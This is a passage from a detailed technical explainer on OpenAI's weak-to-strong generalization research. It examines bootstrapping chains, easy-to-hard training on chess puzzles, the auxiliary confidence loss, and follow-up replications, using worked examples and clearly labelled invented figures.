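Here, $p$ is the PGR of a single step, measured from the model that wrote the labels. Take an invented chain that starts with a supervisor at 20%, passes through models with ceilings of 35% and 48%, and ends with a model whose ceiling is 60%. If $p$ is 0.4 at every step, the scores are:

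| Step | Supervisor's score | Student's ceiling | Student's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 35% | 26% |
| 2 | 26% | 48% | 34.8% |
| 3 | 34.8% | 60% | 44.9% |

If the largest model learned directly from the first supervisor with the same $p$ of 0.4, it would score 36%. If $p$ fell to 0.1 because of the wide gap between the two models, it would score 24%.

The authors' explanation accounts for the difference between 24% and 36%. The further rise to 44.9% has another cause: by the last step, the labels come from a model that solves 34.8% of the puzzles instead of 20%. With $s_0$ for the first supervisor's score and $s_2$ for the score of the last intermediate model, the chain's advantage over a single step with the same $p$ is

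$$(1 - p)(s_2 - s_0)$$

In the example, this is 0.6 × 14.8, or 8.9 percentage points. The advantage is positive whenever the last intermediate model is better than the first supervisor and $p$ is below 1. If every step recovered only 0.1, the advantage would be smaller, with the chain ending at 27.7% instead of 24%.

A chain can therefore help even if PGR does not fall as the gap widens, but how PGR varies with the gap still matters. If PGR rose with the gap, so that one large step recovered 0.5 and each small step only 0.3, the direct student would score 40% and the chain would end at 40.1%. The better labels would only just make up for the lower recovery at each small step. This is one way bootstrapping could fail to help on a task where direct training across wide gaps already works well.

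In this example, the final student's overall PGR, measured from the first supervisor, is about 0.62. This is well above the 0.4 recovered at each step, but the student's accuracy is still 15 percentage points below its ceiling. The gain is smaller relative to what the largest model could do without fine-tuning. If it could already solve 35% of the puzzles, the chain would have improved it by 10 of a possible 25 points.

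### Do bootstrapped models teach as well as they play?

The arithmetic assumes, perhaps wrongly, that a model trained on weak labels is as good a supervisor as an equally accurate model trained on correct ones. Two models that solve the same number of puzzles can make different mistakes, and some mistakes are easier for a student to learn than others.

Bootstrapping may increase the share of a model's errors that are easy for students to learn, because random mistakes would mostly disappear along the way. A habit such as always moving an attacked queen to safety could pass from the first supervisor to the second model, and then into the labels for the third, even though the second model is more accurate overall than the first.

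This would remove much of the chain's advantage. In the formula, the first supervisor's score counts for only about a fifth of the final result after three steps at $p$ = 0.4, because each step reduces its weight by 40%. Inherited mistakes wouldn't fade this way. If $p$ were 0.4 for the first step but only 0.2 for the two steps with bootstrapped supervisors, the invented chain would end at 36.3%, almost the same as one direct step at 0.4 and still much better than the direct step at 0.1.

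Results from a different kind of training give the concern some support. In *Scaling properties of same-family on-policy distillation*, Bao, Li and colleagues (2026) had teachers score the maths solutions that their students wrote. An intermediate model from a chain scored 53.0%, compared with 39.8% for the original teacher, but produced a slightly worse student. In chess, however, Uzunoğlu and colleagues found that chains trained on unfiltered weak labels beat one-step training by 0.5 to 3.1 percentage points.

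In the 2024 version, Burns and colleagues also suggest that bootstrapping might cause "model collapse", in which models trained on the output of earlier models can gradually lose the rarer parts of the original data. They leave this question to future work. In chess, the chain might lose unusual solutions, such as promoting a pawn to a knight instead of a queen. If the first supervisor never plays such a move, its student will see no examples of it in fine-tuning and must rely on what it learned in pretraining. The rising accuracy makes a severe collapse unlikely over three rounds, but a model could lose a few rare types of solution and still improve on average.

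One way to look for inherited mistakes would be to count how often the final student repeats the first supervisor's wrong moves. If a bootstrapped GPT-4 repeated them much less often than a directly trained one, the intermediate models would be filtering out errors. The study doesn't report this comparison for its chains.

### What the experiment didn't control for

A chain uses models of intermediate sizes, more rounds of training and more puzzles than direct training does. The published comparison doesn't separate the effects of these three differences.

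The study doesn't report a three-round chain without the intermediate sizes, which would have isolated their effect. In that chain, GPT-4 would train on the smallest supervisor's moves and then label new puzzles for a fresh copy of the pretrained GPT-4, which would do the same for another copy. A fresh copy of the same model would probably find the previous copy's mistakes easy to learn, making $p$ much lower than 0.4. Keeping $p$ at 0.4 in the formula gives scores of 36%, 45.6% and 51.4%, which would implausibly make three rounds at full size better than the chain with intermediate models. Without the experiment, it isn't clear how much of the gain comes from the intermediate sizes and how much from relabelling.

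In chess experiments by Uzunoğlu and colleagues, a student with 1 billion parameters solved 34.7% of the test puzzles after training on the unfiltered labels of a supervisor of the same size, which had solved 28.5%. So a student can improve on its supervisor without being larger. However, the same model solved 37.7% when trained on correct labels, so the supervisor was performing below what a model of its size could achieve. In OpenAI's setup, the first supervisor had already trained on 50,000 correct answers, so a same-sized student would have had little or no room to improve.

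A separate problem is that a full chain uses 150,000 weakly labelled puzzles and direct training uses 50,000, although the final student trains on 50,000 in both methods. A fairer comparison would include a direct student trained on 150,000 puzzles labelled by the first supervisor. It's hard to predict how that student would do, because more labels would help it average out the supervisor's random mistakes but also give it more opportunities to learn the systematic ones.

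Bootstrapping also takes more computation. Its three rounds of fine-tuning total about 23,400 updates, compared with 7,800 for direct training. Most of the additional updates are to smaller models, which take less computation to train, so the increase is probably minor for a developer that already has the intermediate models. A developer without them would have to pretrain them first.

Every chain had three rounds, so the results can't show how many rounds are best. In the invented example, a single intermediate model with a ceiling of 48% would raise the final score from 36% to 42.7%, and adding the smaller intermediate model would raise it only to 44.9%. If supervisors passed on their mistakes in every round, the shorter chain could do better.

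## Can a model trained only on easy puzzles solve hard ones?

In a second chess experiment, Burns and colleagues trained models on correct answers to easy puzzles only, without a weak supervisor. The models improved on puzzles much harder than those they had trained on. On the hardest puzzles, they did no better than models without fine-tuning.

### Why leave out the hard puzzles?

A weak supervisor makes more mistakes on some problems than on others. A small model may solve most easy puzzles but miss most hard ones, and people supervising a very capable AI system could show a similar pattern. Burns and colleagues describe this as a natural kind of systematic error, which a student model could learn to copy.

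One way to work around a weak supervisor is to train the student only on cases the supervisor can label reliably, in the hope that the student will also do well on harder ones. The researchers call this easy-to-hard generalization. They tested the best case, in which the supervisor is always right about easy puzzles and never labels a hard one, by training the student only on easy puzzles with correct answers.

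In this experiment, all the training answers are right, but many of the test puzzles are harder than any in the training set. The main experiments instead train the model on weak labels, many of which are wrong, and test it on similar puzzles. Burns and colleagues say it is unclear which problem is more relevant to supervising superhuman models. Both would probably occur in practice, because supervisors can't always tell which cases they understand.

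### How puzzles get their ratings

Lichess treats every attempt at a puzzle as a rated game between the player and the puzzle. If the player finds the solution, the player's rating goes up and the puzzle's goes down. If the player fails, the reverse happens. A puzzle that strong players fail to solve therefore ends up with a high rating.

In the standard Elo system, a player with rating $R$ has the following chance of solving a puzzle with rating $D$:

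$$P = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(D-R)/400}}$$

By this formula, a player rated 1500 solves about 98% of puzzles rated 800, half of those rated 1500 and 5% of those rated 2000. Burns and colleagues describe the puzzle ratings as Elo scores, but Lichess uses Glicko-2, a later system that also tracks how uncertain each rating is.

New puzzles have volatile ratings. Lichess' *New Puzzles are here!* predicted that the ratings would settle within days, since users were attempting three million puzzles a day. Some uncertainty remains after that. One sample entry in the Lichess database has a rating of 1760 with a deviation of 80 after 72 attempts, so its plausible range is about 1600 to 1920. If the ratings in OpenAI's collection were similarly uncertain, two cutoffs 100 points apart would separate puzzles only roughly.

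### Do the ratings measure difficulty for a model?

Burns and colleagues give two reasons for caution. The first is that a puzzle's rating reflects the difficulty of the whole solution, while their models only had to find the first move. In another sample puzzle from Lichess, rated 2671, the solver has to give check with a rook, give up that rook for a bishop, attack the king and a rook at once with the queen, and then capture the rook it attacked. A model would only have to find the first rook check.

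The puzzle ratings come from human attempts, so they may not reflect how hard a puzzle is for a model. Later tests suggest that puzzles that are harder for people are generally harder for models too. *Grounded Chess Reasoning in Language Models via Master Distillation* (2026) reports that GPT-5 solved 95% of beginner puzzles, 84% of intermediate ones, 54% of advanced ones and 31% of expert ones. Gemini 3 Pro solved 88% of beginner puzzles and 44% of expert ones. Unlike OpenAI's 2023 models, both wrote out long analyses before answering.

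*Benchmarking Prompt Optimization of Large Language Models With Chess* (Lesort, López de Aberasturi Gómez and colleagues, 2026) also found that language models solve higher-rated puzzles less often. But the models had to find every move of the solution, and all the puzzles rated above 2000 required three to five moves. Scores on these puzzles would therefore have dropped even if no single move was harder to find.

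*Easy2Hard-Bench* (Ding, Deng and colleagues, 2024) avoided this problem by using only puzzles with one-move solutions. The language models tested generally did worse as puzzle ratings rose, though Claude 3 Opus did better on the harder puzzles. So human ratings are a reasonable guide to difficulty over a wide range, but not for every model.

### The experiment

Burns and colleagues classed puzzles rated above 2000 as hard. They tried six cutoffs for easy puzzles, from 800 to 1300 in steps of 100, and trained only on puzzles rated below the cutoff. The paper's two example puzzles are rated 695, which is easy under every cutoff, and 2253, which is hard.

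For each difficulty cutoff, OpenAI's researchers fine-tuned models of several sizes on 50,000 randomly chosen puzzles. They used only 25,000 for the 800 cutoff because the dataset didn't contain 50,000 puzzles that easy. Differences between the results for the 800 cutoff and the others could therefore come from the amount of training data as well as its difficulty.

The researchers compared each model with two others of the same size, one fine-tuned on puzzles of all ratings and one not fine-tuned (the zero-shot baseline). They measured accuracy on all the test puzzles and on the hard ones alone. For the 900 and 1200 cutoffs, they also plotted accuracy against puzzle rating and added models trained only on hard puzzles.

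### How far the gains reached

Models trained on easy puzzles beat the zero-shot baseline on the full test set, even with the 800 cutoff. The gains extended beyond the training range, often to puzzles rated 1500 or higher. But on puzzles rated above 2000, the models scored about the same as the baseline or slightly below it.

A good average can hide a lack of progress on hard puzzles if the test set contains few of them. The following scores are invented:

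| Puzzle rating | Share of test set | No fine-tuning | Trained on easy puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1300 | 40% | 40% | 70% |
| 1300 to 2000 | 45% | 25% | 35% |
| Above 2000 | 15% | 10% | 9% |
| All puzzles | 100% | 28.8% | 45.1% |

Overall accuracy rises by 16 percentage points here, but accuracy on the hard puzzles, which the supervisor couldn't have labelled, falls from 10% to 9%. That drop might be noise. Only 750 of the 5,000 test puzzles (15%) are hard, so the difference between the two scores has a standard error of up to 1.5 percentage points. The results on hard puzzles are better evidence that training on easy puzzles didn't help than that it did harm.

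If there was a small loss, it may be because easy and hard puzzles tend to have different kinds of solution. The answer to the puzzle rated 695 is Qxc1+, a capture with check, while the answer to the one rated 2253 is Qf5, which is neither a capture nor a check. A model trained only on easy puzzles might learn to favour captures and checks, and so do worse when the best move is neither. Two examples aren't enough to establish this, but scoring the hard puzzles separately for each kind of move would be a simple way to test it.

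Whether the experiment counts as a success depends partly on which puzzles count as hard. Schwarzschild and colleagues' 2021 dataset sets the cutoff at a rating of 1385. *Stability and Generalization in Looped Transformers* (2026), which studies networks that apply the same layers repeatedly, trains on puzzles rated below 1600 and tests on those rated 1600 to 2000. OpenAI's models often improved on puzzles above the 2021 cutoff. They failed to improve only on puzzles rated above both the 2026 test range and the level most human players reach.

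Ding and colleagues studied the same question with an existing version of GPT-2 trained on chess games. They divided their training puzzles into seven bands of difficulty and fine-tuned one model on each, plus another on a random mixture of the same size. The single-band models usually gained most over the mixture model on test puzzles close to their training difficulty. These gains extended across a wider range of difficulties in chess than in the mathematics tasks, which they tested with GPT-3.5 Turbo. This fits OpenAI's finding that easy puzzles help most with fairly easy puzzles, although OpenAI compared against a model with no puzzle training, which is easier to beat than one trained on mixed puzzles.

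### Did the training elicit skill or add it?

The gains on medium puzzles seem to come from eliciting skill the models already had. A model can learn little about the tactics in a puzzle rated 1500 from puzzles rated below 800, but it can learn from them to predict the best move instead of the move a human would play. A model that had already learned the tactics in pretraining could then apply them to harder positions.

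Another possible explanation is that the models learned some new chess from the easy puzzles and reused it, since simple patterns such as a back-rank checkmate also occur in harder puzzles. Some puzzles rated 1500 may also have been little harder for the models than the training puzzles, because only the first move counted.

The lack of improvement on hard puzzles is also ambiguous. The models may have lacked the necessary skill, or they may have had it but easy examples weren't enough to bring it out. Training on hard puzzles would help narrow this down. If it didn't improve accuracy on new hard puzzles either, the models probably lacked the skill and couldn't acquire it from 50,000 examples. If it did improve accuracy, the hard examples either taught the models new skill or were better than easy ones at bringing out skill they already had. Burns and colleagues plot the models trained on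 hard puzzles but don't discuss this comparison.

Other research provides some evidence that missing skill can be the limit. Lesort and colleagues cite an experiment by Hwang and colleagues in which reinforcement learning on chess stalled at 25% to 30% puzzle accuracy. Hwang and colleagues suspected that their general-purpose models had not learned to track the board well enough for further training to build on that skill. OpenAI's models had probably seen many more complete games than a typical language model, so their limit may have been higher.

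The average accuracy result is more encouraging for weak supervision. Models trained on correct answers to easy puzzles scored above their zero-shot baseline, while some students of much weaker supervisors scored below it. This suggests that a weak supervisor could train a better student by labelling only the puzzles it can solve instead of all of them, as long as it can identify which ones those are.

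Burns and colleagues tried a rough version of this by training students only on the 5% to 20% of examples the supervisor was most confident about. In both chess and the language tasks, this filtering helped when the labels were very poor, for example 60% correct, but not once label accuracy reached about 70% to 80%. Discarding most of the data may do more harm than good when most of the labels are already right.

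### Choosing puzzles by what models can solve

In *Level Up*, Inamdar, Anderson and colleagues (2026) measured a puzzle's difficulty by how strong a model has to be to solve it, rather than by human ratings. They used Maia-2, a chess network that predicts how a player of a given rating would move. Changing the rating in its input makes it play better or worse, so the researchers could treat its settings from 1000 to 1900 as ten models of increasing strength.

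They then looked for what they call transitional problems. Let $\phi_p(M_i)$ be 1 if the model at setting $i$ finds the best move in puzzle $p$, and 0 if it doesn't. The puzzle is transitional at level $k$ if

$$\phi_p(M_i) = 0 \text{ for all } i < k \quad\text{and}\quad \phi_p(M_i) = 1 \text{ for all } i \geq k$$

A puzzle is transitional at 1400 if Maia-2 misses it at every setting up to 1300 and solves it at every setting from 1400 upwards. If the model also solved it at 1100, the researchers would leave it out, because a single success at a low setting could be luck. They kept 20,000 puzzles for each of nine levels, out of about 5.8 million.

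Inamdar and colleagues fine-tuned the weakest setting on these puzzles in order from the lowest level to the highest. This gave a relative improvement over random sampling of 6.0% on puzzles and 9.9% in a parallel experiment with positions from ordinary games. The reverse order did worse than random sampling. A model trained on the game positions in rising order also solved 35.5% of puzzles, more than with any other order they tried. These training runs had at most 180 updates, compared with about 7,800 in OpenAI's experiments, so the advantage might shrink with longer training.

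When the researchers ordered puzzles by human rating instead, they found almost no benefit over random sampling. The average human rating of the transitional puzzles rose only from 1525 at the lowest level to 1646 at the highest, while the model setting needed to solve them rose by 800 points. Human ratings therefore only loosely matched how difficult the puzzles were for the network, even though it was designed to imitate people. OpenAI's rating cutoffs probably included some puzzles that were hard for its models and excluded others that were easy.

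The full training sequence in *Level Up* includes the hardest level, so the paper doesn't test whether easy puzzles are enough. In a smaller experiment that comes closer to testing this, Inamdar and colleagues trained Maia-2, at different settings, on puzzles from a single level, then tested it on new puzzles one level above its current setting. Training on that next level almost always produced the biggest improvement. This is partly expected because the training and test puzzles then came from the same level, but it also means easier puzzles were not a full substitute.

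A weak supervisor would struggle to provide this kind of training. Inamdar and colleagues had the correct answer to every puzzle, so they could check which ones the stronger settings solved and select those just beyond the model's ability. A supervisor no better than the model's current setting would, by definition, get all of those puzzles wrong.

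## How do the chess results compare with the language classification tasks?

Burns and colleagues found that when students were trained directly on the weak labels, larger students recovered more of the performance gap than smaller ones on the language classification tasks, but less of it in chess. The tasks also differed in their labels, training schedules and scoring, so this contrast doesn't show that a model is harder to supervise when it writes an answer than when it chooses one.

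### PGR on the three kinds of task

The 22 classification datasets cover subjects such as ethics, common-sense reasoning and the sentiment of tweets. The researchers converted multiple-choice questions by pairing each question with one candidate answer at a time, and the model classified each pair as right or wrong. They kept roughly equal numbers of right and wrong pairs, so a model that guesses scores about 50%.

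The median PGR across the language classification datasets was above 20% even when very weak supervisors trained students with many orders of magnitude more compute. It rose with the size of both supervisor and student, and was often above 50% for the largest students. GPT-4 typically recovered about half of the performance gap when a GPT-2-level model supervised it.

Results were much worse for reward modelling, the task of predicting which reply a person would prefer. Students trained on weak labels usually recovered only about 10% of the performance gap, and almost never more than 20%, even when the supervisor was not much smaller than the student.

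Chess results fall only roughly between those for language classification and reward modelling. When the supervisor and student were close in size, the performance gap recovered (PGR) in chess could exceed 40%, close to the classification results. With the smallest supervisors, PGR was near zero, no better than in reward modelling and possibly worse.

The classification results look less impressive next to prompting. On seven of the datasets, the researchers put five examples labelled by the weak supervisor in the student's prompt instead of fine-tuning it. Small students did badly, but the largest did about as well as they did with direct fine-tuning on weak labels, or better. So the largest models may not have needed that fine-tuning for classification, just as some chess students would have done better without it.

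### The auxiliary confidence loss

The method that helped most in classification partly rewards the student for being confident in its own predictions. With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, it raised the median PGR from about 25% to nearly 80%.

A loss is a number that measures how far a model's predictions are from their targets, and training adjusts the model's weights to reduce it. In direct training, the target is the weak label. The auxiliary confidence loss adds a second target, which is the student's own current answer:

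$$L = (1-\alpha)\,\text{CE}(f(x), f_w(x)) + \alpha\,\text{CE}(f(x), \hat f_t(x))$$

Here, $f(x)$ is the probability the student gives to "right" for example $x$, and $f_w(x)$ is the supervisor's probability. $\hat f_t(x)$ is the student's definite answer, which is 1 if $f(x)$ is above a threshold $t$ and 0 otherwise. CE is cross-entropy, a standard measure of the mismatch between a prediction and its target. The weight $\alpha$ sets how much the student's own answer counts.

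Because of the way cross-entropy works, the two terms are equivalent to a single target that mixes the supervisor's label with the student's answer:

$$(1-\alpha) f_w(x) + \alpha \hat f_t(x)$$

Suppose the supervisor gives a candidate answer a 30% chance of being right, and the student gives it 80%. Direct training would pull the student towards 30%. With $\alpha$ at 0.75 and the threshold at 0.5, the target is 0.25 × 0.3 + 0.75 × 1 = 0.825, so the student keeps its answer and becomes slightly more confident in it. With $\alpha$ at 0.5, the target is 0.65, so the student becomes less confident but still favours the same answer.

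The researchers raised $\alpha$ steadily from zero over the first fifth of training, to 0.75 for the largest students and 0.5 for the others. Students therefore first learn the task from the weak labels and only later start to depart from them.

Burns and colleagues found that students trained this way copied fewer of their supervisors' mistakes. On many datasets, the students recovered nearly the whole performance gap even with the smallest supervisors. But smaller students did slightly worse than with direct training. A student that is only a little better than its supervisor benefits less from disagreeing with it, and more of the student's confident answers will be wrong.

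### Why the loss doesn't carry over directly to chess

The difficulty is the threshold $t$, which the researchers reset for every batch so that exactly half of the student's answers counted as "right". Otherwise, if a student leaned towards "right" on nearly every example, all of those answers would count as confirmed, and training could push the student further in that direction. The researchers could use a half because they knew the datasets were balanced. This balancing made little difference for most datasets and pairs of models, but it improved the results significantly in a few cases.

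Chess answers can't be balanced like those in a yes/no dataset, where every example has the same two possible answers. Each chess position has its own set of legal moves, so nobody can say in advance what share of a batch should have the answer Qxc1+, which is illegal in most positions. Burns and colleagues say that this balancing is practical only for classification with a small number of classes.

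A version of the loss without balancing would still be possible. In the puzzle rated 695, where the invented supervisor answered Qe6, suppose the student predicted Qxc1+. If $\alpha$ were 0.75, the student would train on a mixture of the two moves, with a weight of 0.25 on Qe6 and 0.75 on Qxc1+. That would help here because Qxc1+ is correct. But the student could equally have predicted a different wrong move, and the loss would then reinforce that move instead. This can't happen in a yes/no task when the label is wrong, because the only other answer is correct.

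EleutherAI mentions chess as a task on which the confidence loss was not effective, but Burns and colleagues report no chess results for it. The loss may still help on tasks with many possible answers. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* tests it on ImageNet, which has 1,000 image categories, and the student scored 68.3% with the loss and 66.8% with direct training. However, ImageNet's categories are the same for every image, which makes it an easier case than chess.

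The researchers also tried a variant that multiplies the supervisor's probability for each answer by the student's and rescales the products to sum to 1. This variant doesn't depend on the rest of the batch, so they thought it might suit tasks where the model generates its answer. In preliminary trials on two classification datasets, it beat direct training but did much worse than the main confidence loss.

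This variant would have had no effect with the chess study's hard labels. A hard label for Qe6 gives that move a probability of 1 and every other move 0. Multiplying by the student's probabilities leaves zero everywhere except Qe6, so rescaling gives the same label again. For the variant to have an effect, the supervisor would have to supply soft labels, which give some probability to moves other than the one it rates highest.

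### Each method suited a different task

Bootstrapping improved results in chess, but it helped little in language classification and not at all in reward modelling. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* reports that bootstrapping made the student slightly worse on ImageNet, at 65.7% compared with 66.8% for direct training.

The researchers improved the reward modelling results by adding a stage of training before training the student on weak labels. In this stage, the student learned to predict the text of the conversations and replies in the preference data, but the training text didn't indicate which replies people had preferred. This raised PGR by about 10 to 20 percentage points, measured against a ceiling model that had received the same extra training. When the researchers also stopped training at the point where the student scored best against the correct answers,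 PGR reached about 30% to 40%, similar to the other tasks. Developers who depend on weak labels can't use this second step, because they don't have the correct answers.

Burns and colleagues suggest that this kind of text prediction could help in any of their tasks. The models had already done something close to it for chess, because their pretraining included game records in the same format as the puzzles.

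In the paper's opening comparison, the best result for classification comes from the confidence loss, the best for chess from bootstrapping and the best for reward modelling from the extra text prediction. Because the methods differ, the heights of these results should not be read as a ranking of the tasks.

### What else differed between the tasks

| | Language classification | Chess | Reward modelling |
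|---|---|---|---|
| Answer | One of two classes | A move | The better of two replies |
| Weak label | Soft: a probability | Hard: a single move | Soft: a probability |
| How the model answers | Classifier with two outputs | Ordinary text output | One score for each reply |
| Passes through the data | Two | Five | One |
| Early stopping | Yes, using weak labels | No | No |
| Examples per batch | 32 | 32 | 220 |
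| Accuracy from guessing | 50% | Close to zero | 50% |
| Source of correct answers | Existing benchmarks | Chess engine | Human raters |
| What the results summarise | Median of 22 datasets | One dataset | One mixture of datasets |

Chess differs from the classification tasks in other ways besides requiring the model to generate a move. Any of these differences could have changed PGR, alone or in combination, and so could the subject matter. The study tests the effect of early stopping separately in tasks other than chess, but it does not separately test the effect of the answer format.

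The reward modelling results are a good reason to doubt that the answer format explains the whole difference. Like the classification tasks, reward modelling has two possible answers, soft labels and a 50% chance level, but its PGR was far lower. Wen and colleagues also found low PGRs on three tasks with two possible answers: predicting which chat reply people prefer, checking mathematical solutions and checking code. Most of the methods they tuned by hand reached a PGR of only about 0.2.

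These comparisons concern how high PGR is and are less useful for explaining why it falls as students grow. PGR also dropped in the study's image experiment, where the student with the higher ceiling had the lower PGR, and those models chose categories rather than generating output. But the experiment had only two students, and they used different types of network, so the drop may not reflect a trend.

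In the classification tasks, stopping each run at its best point according to the correct answers raised PGR by 15 percentage points over the end of training, and by 10 points over early stopping based on weak labels. The researchers used the weak-label method, which therefore raised PGR by about 5 points. A similar effect in chess would be too small to explain the contrast with classification. The effect may have been larger in chess, though, because the chess students made five passes through their data instead of two.

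Taking a median also makes classification look more uniform than it was. On some datasets, accuracy fell as models grew, even when they trained on correct answers, and the confidence loss helped little. A few of the 22 datasets may have behaved much like chess. Readers can't check what those datasets have in common, because the researchers replaced dataset names with numbers in the plots for confidentiality.

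Burns and colleagues list the gap between classification and reward modelling as an open question, but they don't raise the same question about chess. They say future work should cover "complicated generative tasks".

### A comparison that would isolate the answer format

A better test would keep the puzzles and models the same and change only the form of the answer. In one version, the model would write the best move, as in the original experiment. In the other, it would read the same game record followed by one candidate move and write "yes" or "no" depending on whether that move was best. Both versions would use hard labels, ordinary text output and the same number of passes through the data.

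If PGR still fell with student size in the yes/no version, having to produce a move could not be the main cause. If it rose, as it did on the classification datasets, the answer format would be the likely explanation. The researchers could then have the model choose from two, four or ten moves to test whether the number of options matters or only whether the model has to generate the move itself.

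The wrong candidates would need to be plausible mistakes, like Qe6, to keep the question difficult. Most random legal moves are so bad that even a small supervisor might reject them, which would leave its score too close to the ceiling for PGR to be reliable.

The experiment could also be reversed by having models write answers to SciQ's science questions instead of judging candidate answers. *EnsemW2S* (2025) comes close, using SciQ for classification and another question set, ARC, for generating answers. But the questions change along with the format, so, as in the comparison with chess, either could explain a difference in results.

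Researchers could test label type separately, since soft labels don't require a fixed set of classes. *Bayesian WeakS-to-Strong from Text Classification to Generation* (2024) extends weak supervision to written answers by attaching a probability to each token, which is a word or part of a word. A chess supervisor could do the same for the moves it writes.

### How the classification results have held up

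The basic finding has held up well with openly available models, but attempts to reproduce the gains from improved training methods have been less successful. EleutherAI found a positive PGR on all 21 datasets it analysed, but none of its changes to the training convincingly increased the PGR.

The confidence loss beat ordinary cross-entropy on 16 of the 21 datasets. If the two were equally likely to win on each dataset, it would win at least that many about 1.3% of the time. Tests that also account for the size of the differences were less favourable, with p-values of 0.135 and 0.079. The confidence loss evidently won often by small amounts and sometimes did worse by larger ones.

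EleutherAI's result doesn't contradict OpenAI's, because EleutherAI used much smaller models. It roughly compared the two by assuming that GPT-4 has about two trillion parameters and that pretraining compute grows with the square of a model's size. On those assumptions, EleutherAI's 8-billion-parameter student had about 1/62,500 of GPT-4's compute and only 256 times as much as its supervisor. OpenAI's plots show little benefit from the confidence loss at those sizes. The jump from 25% to nearly 80% occurred at a compute gap of around ten million times, which EleutherAI didn't test.

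EleutherAI also had the student relabel its own training data, then trained a fresh copy of the same model on the new labels, and did this twice. The chess study did not include a same-size chain like this. PGR did not consistently improve, so the larger models in OpenAI's chess chains may have mattered, not just the relabelling, though a result from classification may not apply to chess. Other attempts trained simple classifiers on the student's internal representations and used them either to relabel all the training data or to remove the examples whose weak labels looked most doubtful. These attempts did worse than the standard recipe.

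Later results cast doubt on EleutherAI's suggestion that standard weak-to-strong training may already bring out nearly everything the student knows about these tasks. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) reuses EleutherAI's code to test 12 pairs of newer models on 15 datasets. On average, the students beat their supervisors but stayed below the ceiling. On questions that the supervisor got wrong but a model of the student's size, trained on correct answers, got right, the student was right only 68% to 77% of the time, depending on the pair.

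Some chess students fell below their zero-shot baseline, and the same paper reports a similar failure in classification. Its experiments originally included three more small supervisors, but on some tasks these made the student less accurate than it had been before weak-to-strong training. The researchers dropped them from the analysis. Weak labels can therefore damage a strong model on yes/no questions too, and leaving out the weakest supervisors makes classification look safer than it is.

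Adding a few correct labels seems to help more than changing the loss. *Balancing Label Quantity and Quality for Scalable Elicitation* (Mallen and Belrose, 2024) compares ways to spend a fixed budget, using hypothetical prices of $1 for a correct label and 10 cents for a weak one. The best plan was to buy only weak labels at $65 and only correct ones at about $4,100. At $257, it was best to train on weak labels first and then on correct ones, with weak labels making up 90% of the total. The confidence loss never improved accuracy in these tests, but putting two labelled examples in each prompt raised accuracy by up to 5 percentage points.

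On Amazon reviews, *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* reports that both of OpenAI's methods did worse than direct training. For one pair of models, PGR was 31% with direct training, 20% with bootstrapping and 17% with the confidence loss. But the supervisor scored 69.7% and the ceiling was 71.3%, so the drop from 31% to 17% amounts to only 0.2 percentage points of accuracy. The researchers also left the model itself unchanged and trained only a linear classifier on top of it, which gives the student less freedom to copy its supervisor's mistakes.

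Much larger improvements may be possible, at least on particular datasets. In experiments by Wen and colleagues, AI agents reached a PGR of 0.97 on chat preferences, compared with 0.23 for the best method the researchers had tuned by hand. The agents could submit predictions for scoring as often as they liked, which made it easier to find methods that suited that one dataset. The agents' best method also beat the hand-tuned ones on mathematics and code. Another of their methods improved a production-scale Claude model's score by only half a point, which was within the noise.

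## Why did recovery fall as the size gap widened?

Burns and colleagues don't settle this question, and none of their chess experiments separates the possible causes. All the students of one supervisor learn from the same moves, so the cause must lie in how larger students respond to them. PGR falls whenever the ceiling rises and student accuracy stays flat, so the question is why larger students, which started out better at chess, often scored little better than smaller ones after training.

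Overfitting to the supervisor's mistakes probably fits the evidence best, but the researchers published no chess training curves that could confirm it.

### Copying the supervisor's mistakes

Supervisor-student agreement is the fraction of test examples on which the two models give the same answer. Burns and colleagues found high agreement after direct training in all three kinds of task, often noticeably higher than the supervisor's accuracy. When agreement exceeds the supervisor's accuracy, some of the shared answers must be wrong. For example, if a supervisor solves 20% of the puzzles and its student plays the same move in 50%, both play the same wrong move in at least 30%.

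Some of these shared mistakes may be coincidences. In the worked example, Qe6 would tempt any player who notices that the queen is attacked, and two models with the same pretraining data might both choose it independently. A comparison with a model of the student's size that hadn't been fine-tuned would show how much agreement the fine-tuning added, but the researchers don't report one for chess.

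Students agreed less with their supervisors as they grew, in chess as in the other tasks, even though larger students have more capacity to fit their supervisors' labels. In language classification, the trend was especially strong on examples the supervisor got wrong. Since agreement fell in both tasks, copying alone can't explain why PGR fell in chess but rose in language classification.

The number of possible answers could account for part of the difference. Unlike a student answering yes/no questions, a chess student that rejects a wrong label may still be wrong. In the invented results below, the larger student copies fewer mistakes but is no more accurate:

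| Student's move | Smaller student | Larger student |
|---|---|---|
| Same as supervisor's, correct | 15% | 15% |
| Same as supervisor's, wrong | 35% | 25% |
| Different, correct | 11% | 11% |
| Different, wrong | 39% | 49% |
| **Agreement** | **50%** | **40%** |
| **Accuracy** | **26%** | **26%** |

This could happen if a large student learned to play at roughly its supervisor's level without learning its exact moves. The published chess plot shows only total agreement, so readers can't tell whether the students did this.

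Lower agreement doesn't rule out copying as a cause either. Suppose a small model agrees with the supervisor on 40% of puzzles before fine-tuning and 50% afterwards, while GPT-4 goes from 25% to 40%. GPT-4 still agrees less often, but fine-tuning has changed its play more.

### Overfitting to the weak labels

A model usually overfits by memorizing its training examples, which makes it worse on new ones. A weak-to-strong student can also learn its supervisor's mistakes as a general pattern. Its accuracy on new examples may then drop before it has seen any training example twice.

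In reward modelling, Burns and colleagues found that the student's accuracy typically rose throughout training when the supervisor and student were close in size. When the gap was large, accuracy often rose at first, then started to fall well before the end of the single training pass. Stopping each run at its best point raised PGR by about 5 percentage points.

Students also overfitted in language classification. When the size gap was large, stopping training at the best point gave a PGR 15 points higher than stopping according to the weak labels. With the auxiliary confidence loss, the difference was only about 5 points, so the students overfitted less.

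If chess students behaved the same way, PGR would fall as the gap widened. They also had more opportunity to overfit, because they trained for five passes through the data without early stopping. Overfitting would also explain why some large students ended up below their zero-shot baseline.

The main objection to overfitting as the explanation is that students also overfitted in classification, where PGR rose with student size. If overfitting explains the fall in chess, it must have done more damage there, perhaps because of the longer training or another difference between the tasks. In preliminary trials, the researchers found no significant improvement from stronger weight decay and dropout, which discourage a close fit to the training data, or from restricting fine-tuning to small, low-rank changes in the weights. But they didn't tune these methods fully, and they don't say whether they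 tried them on chess.

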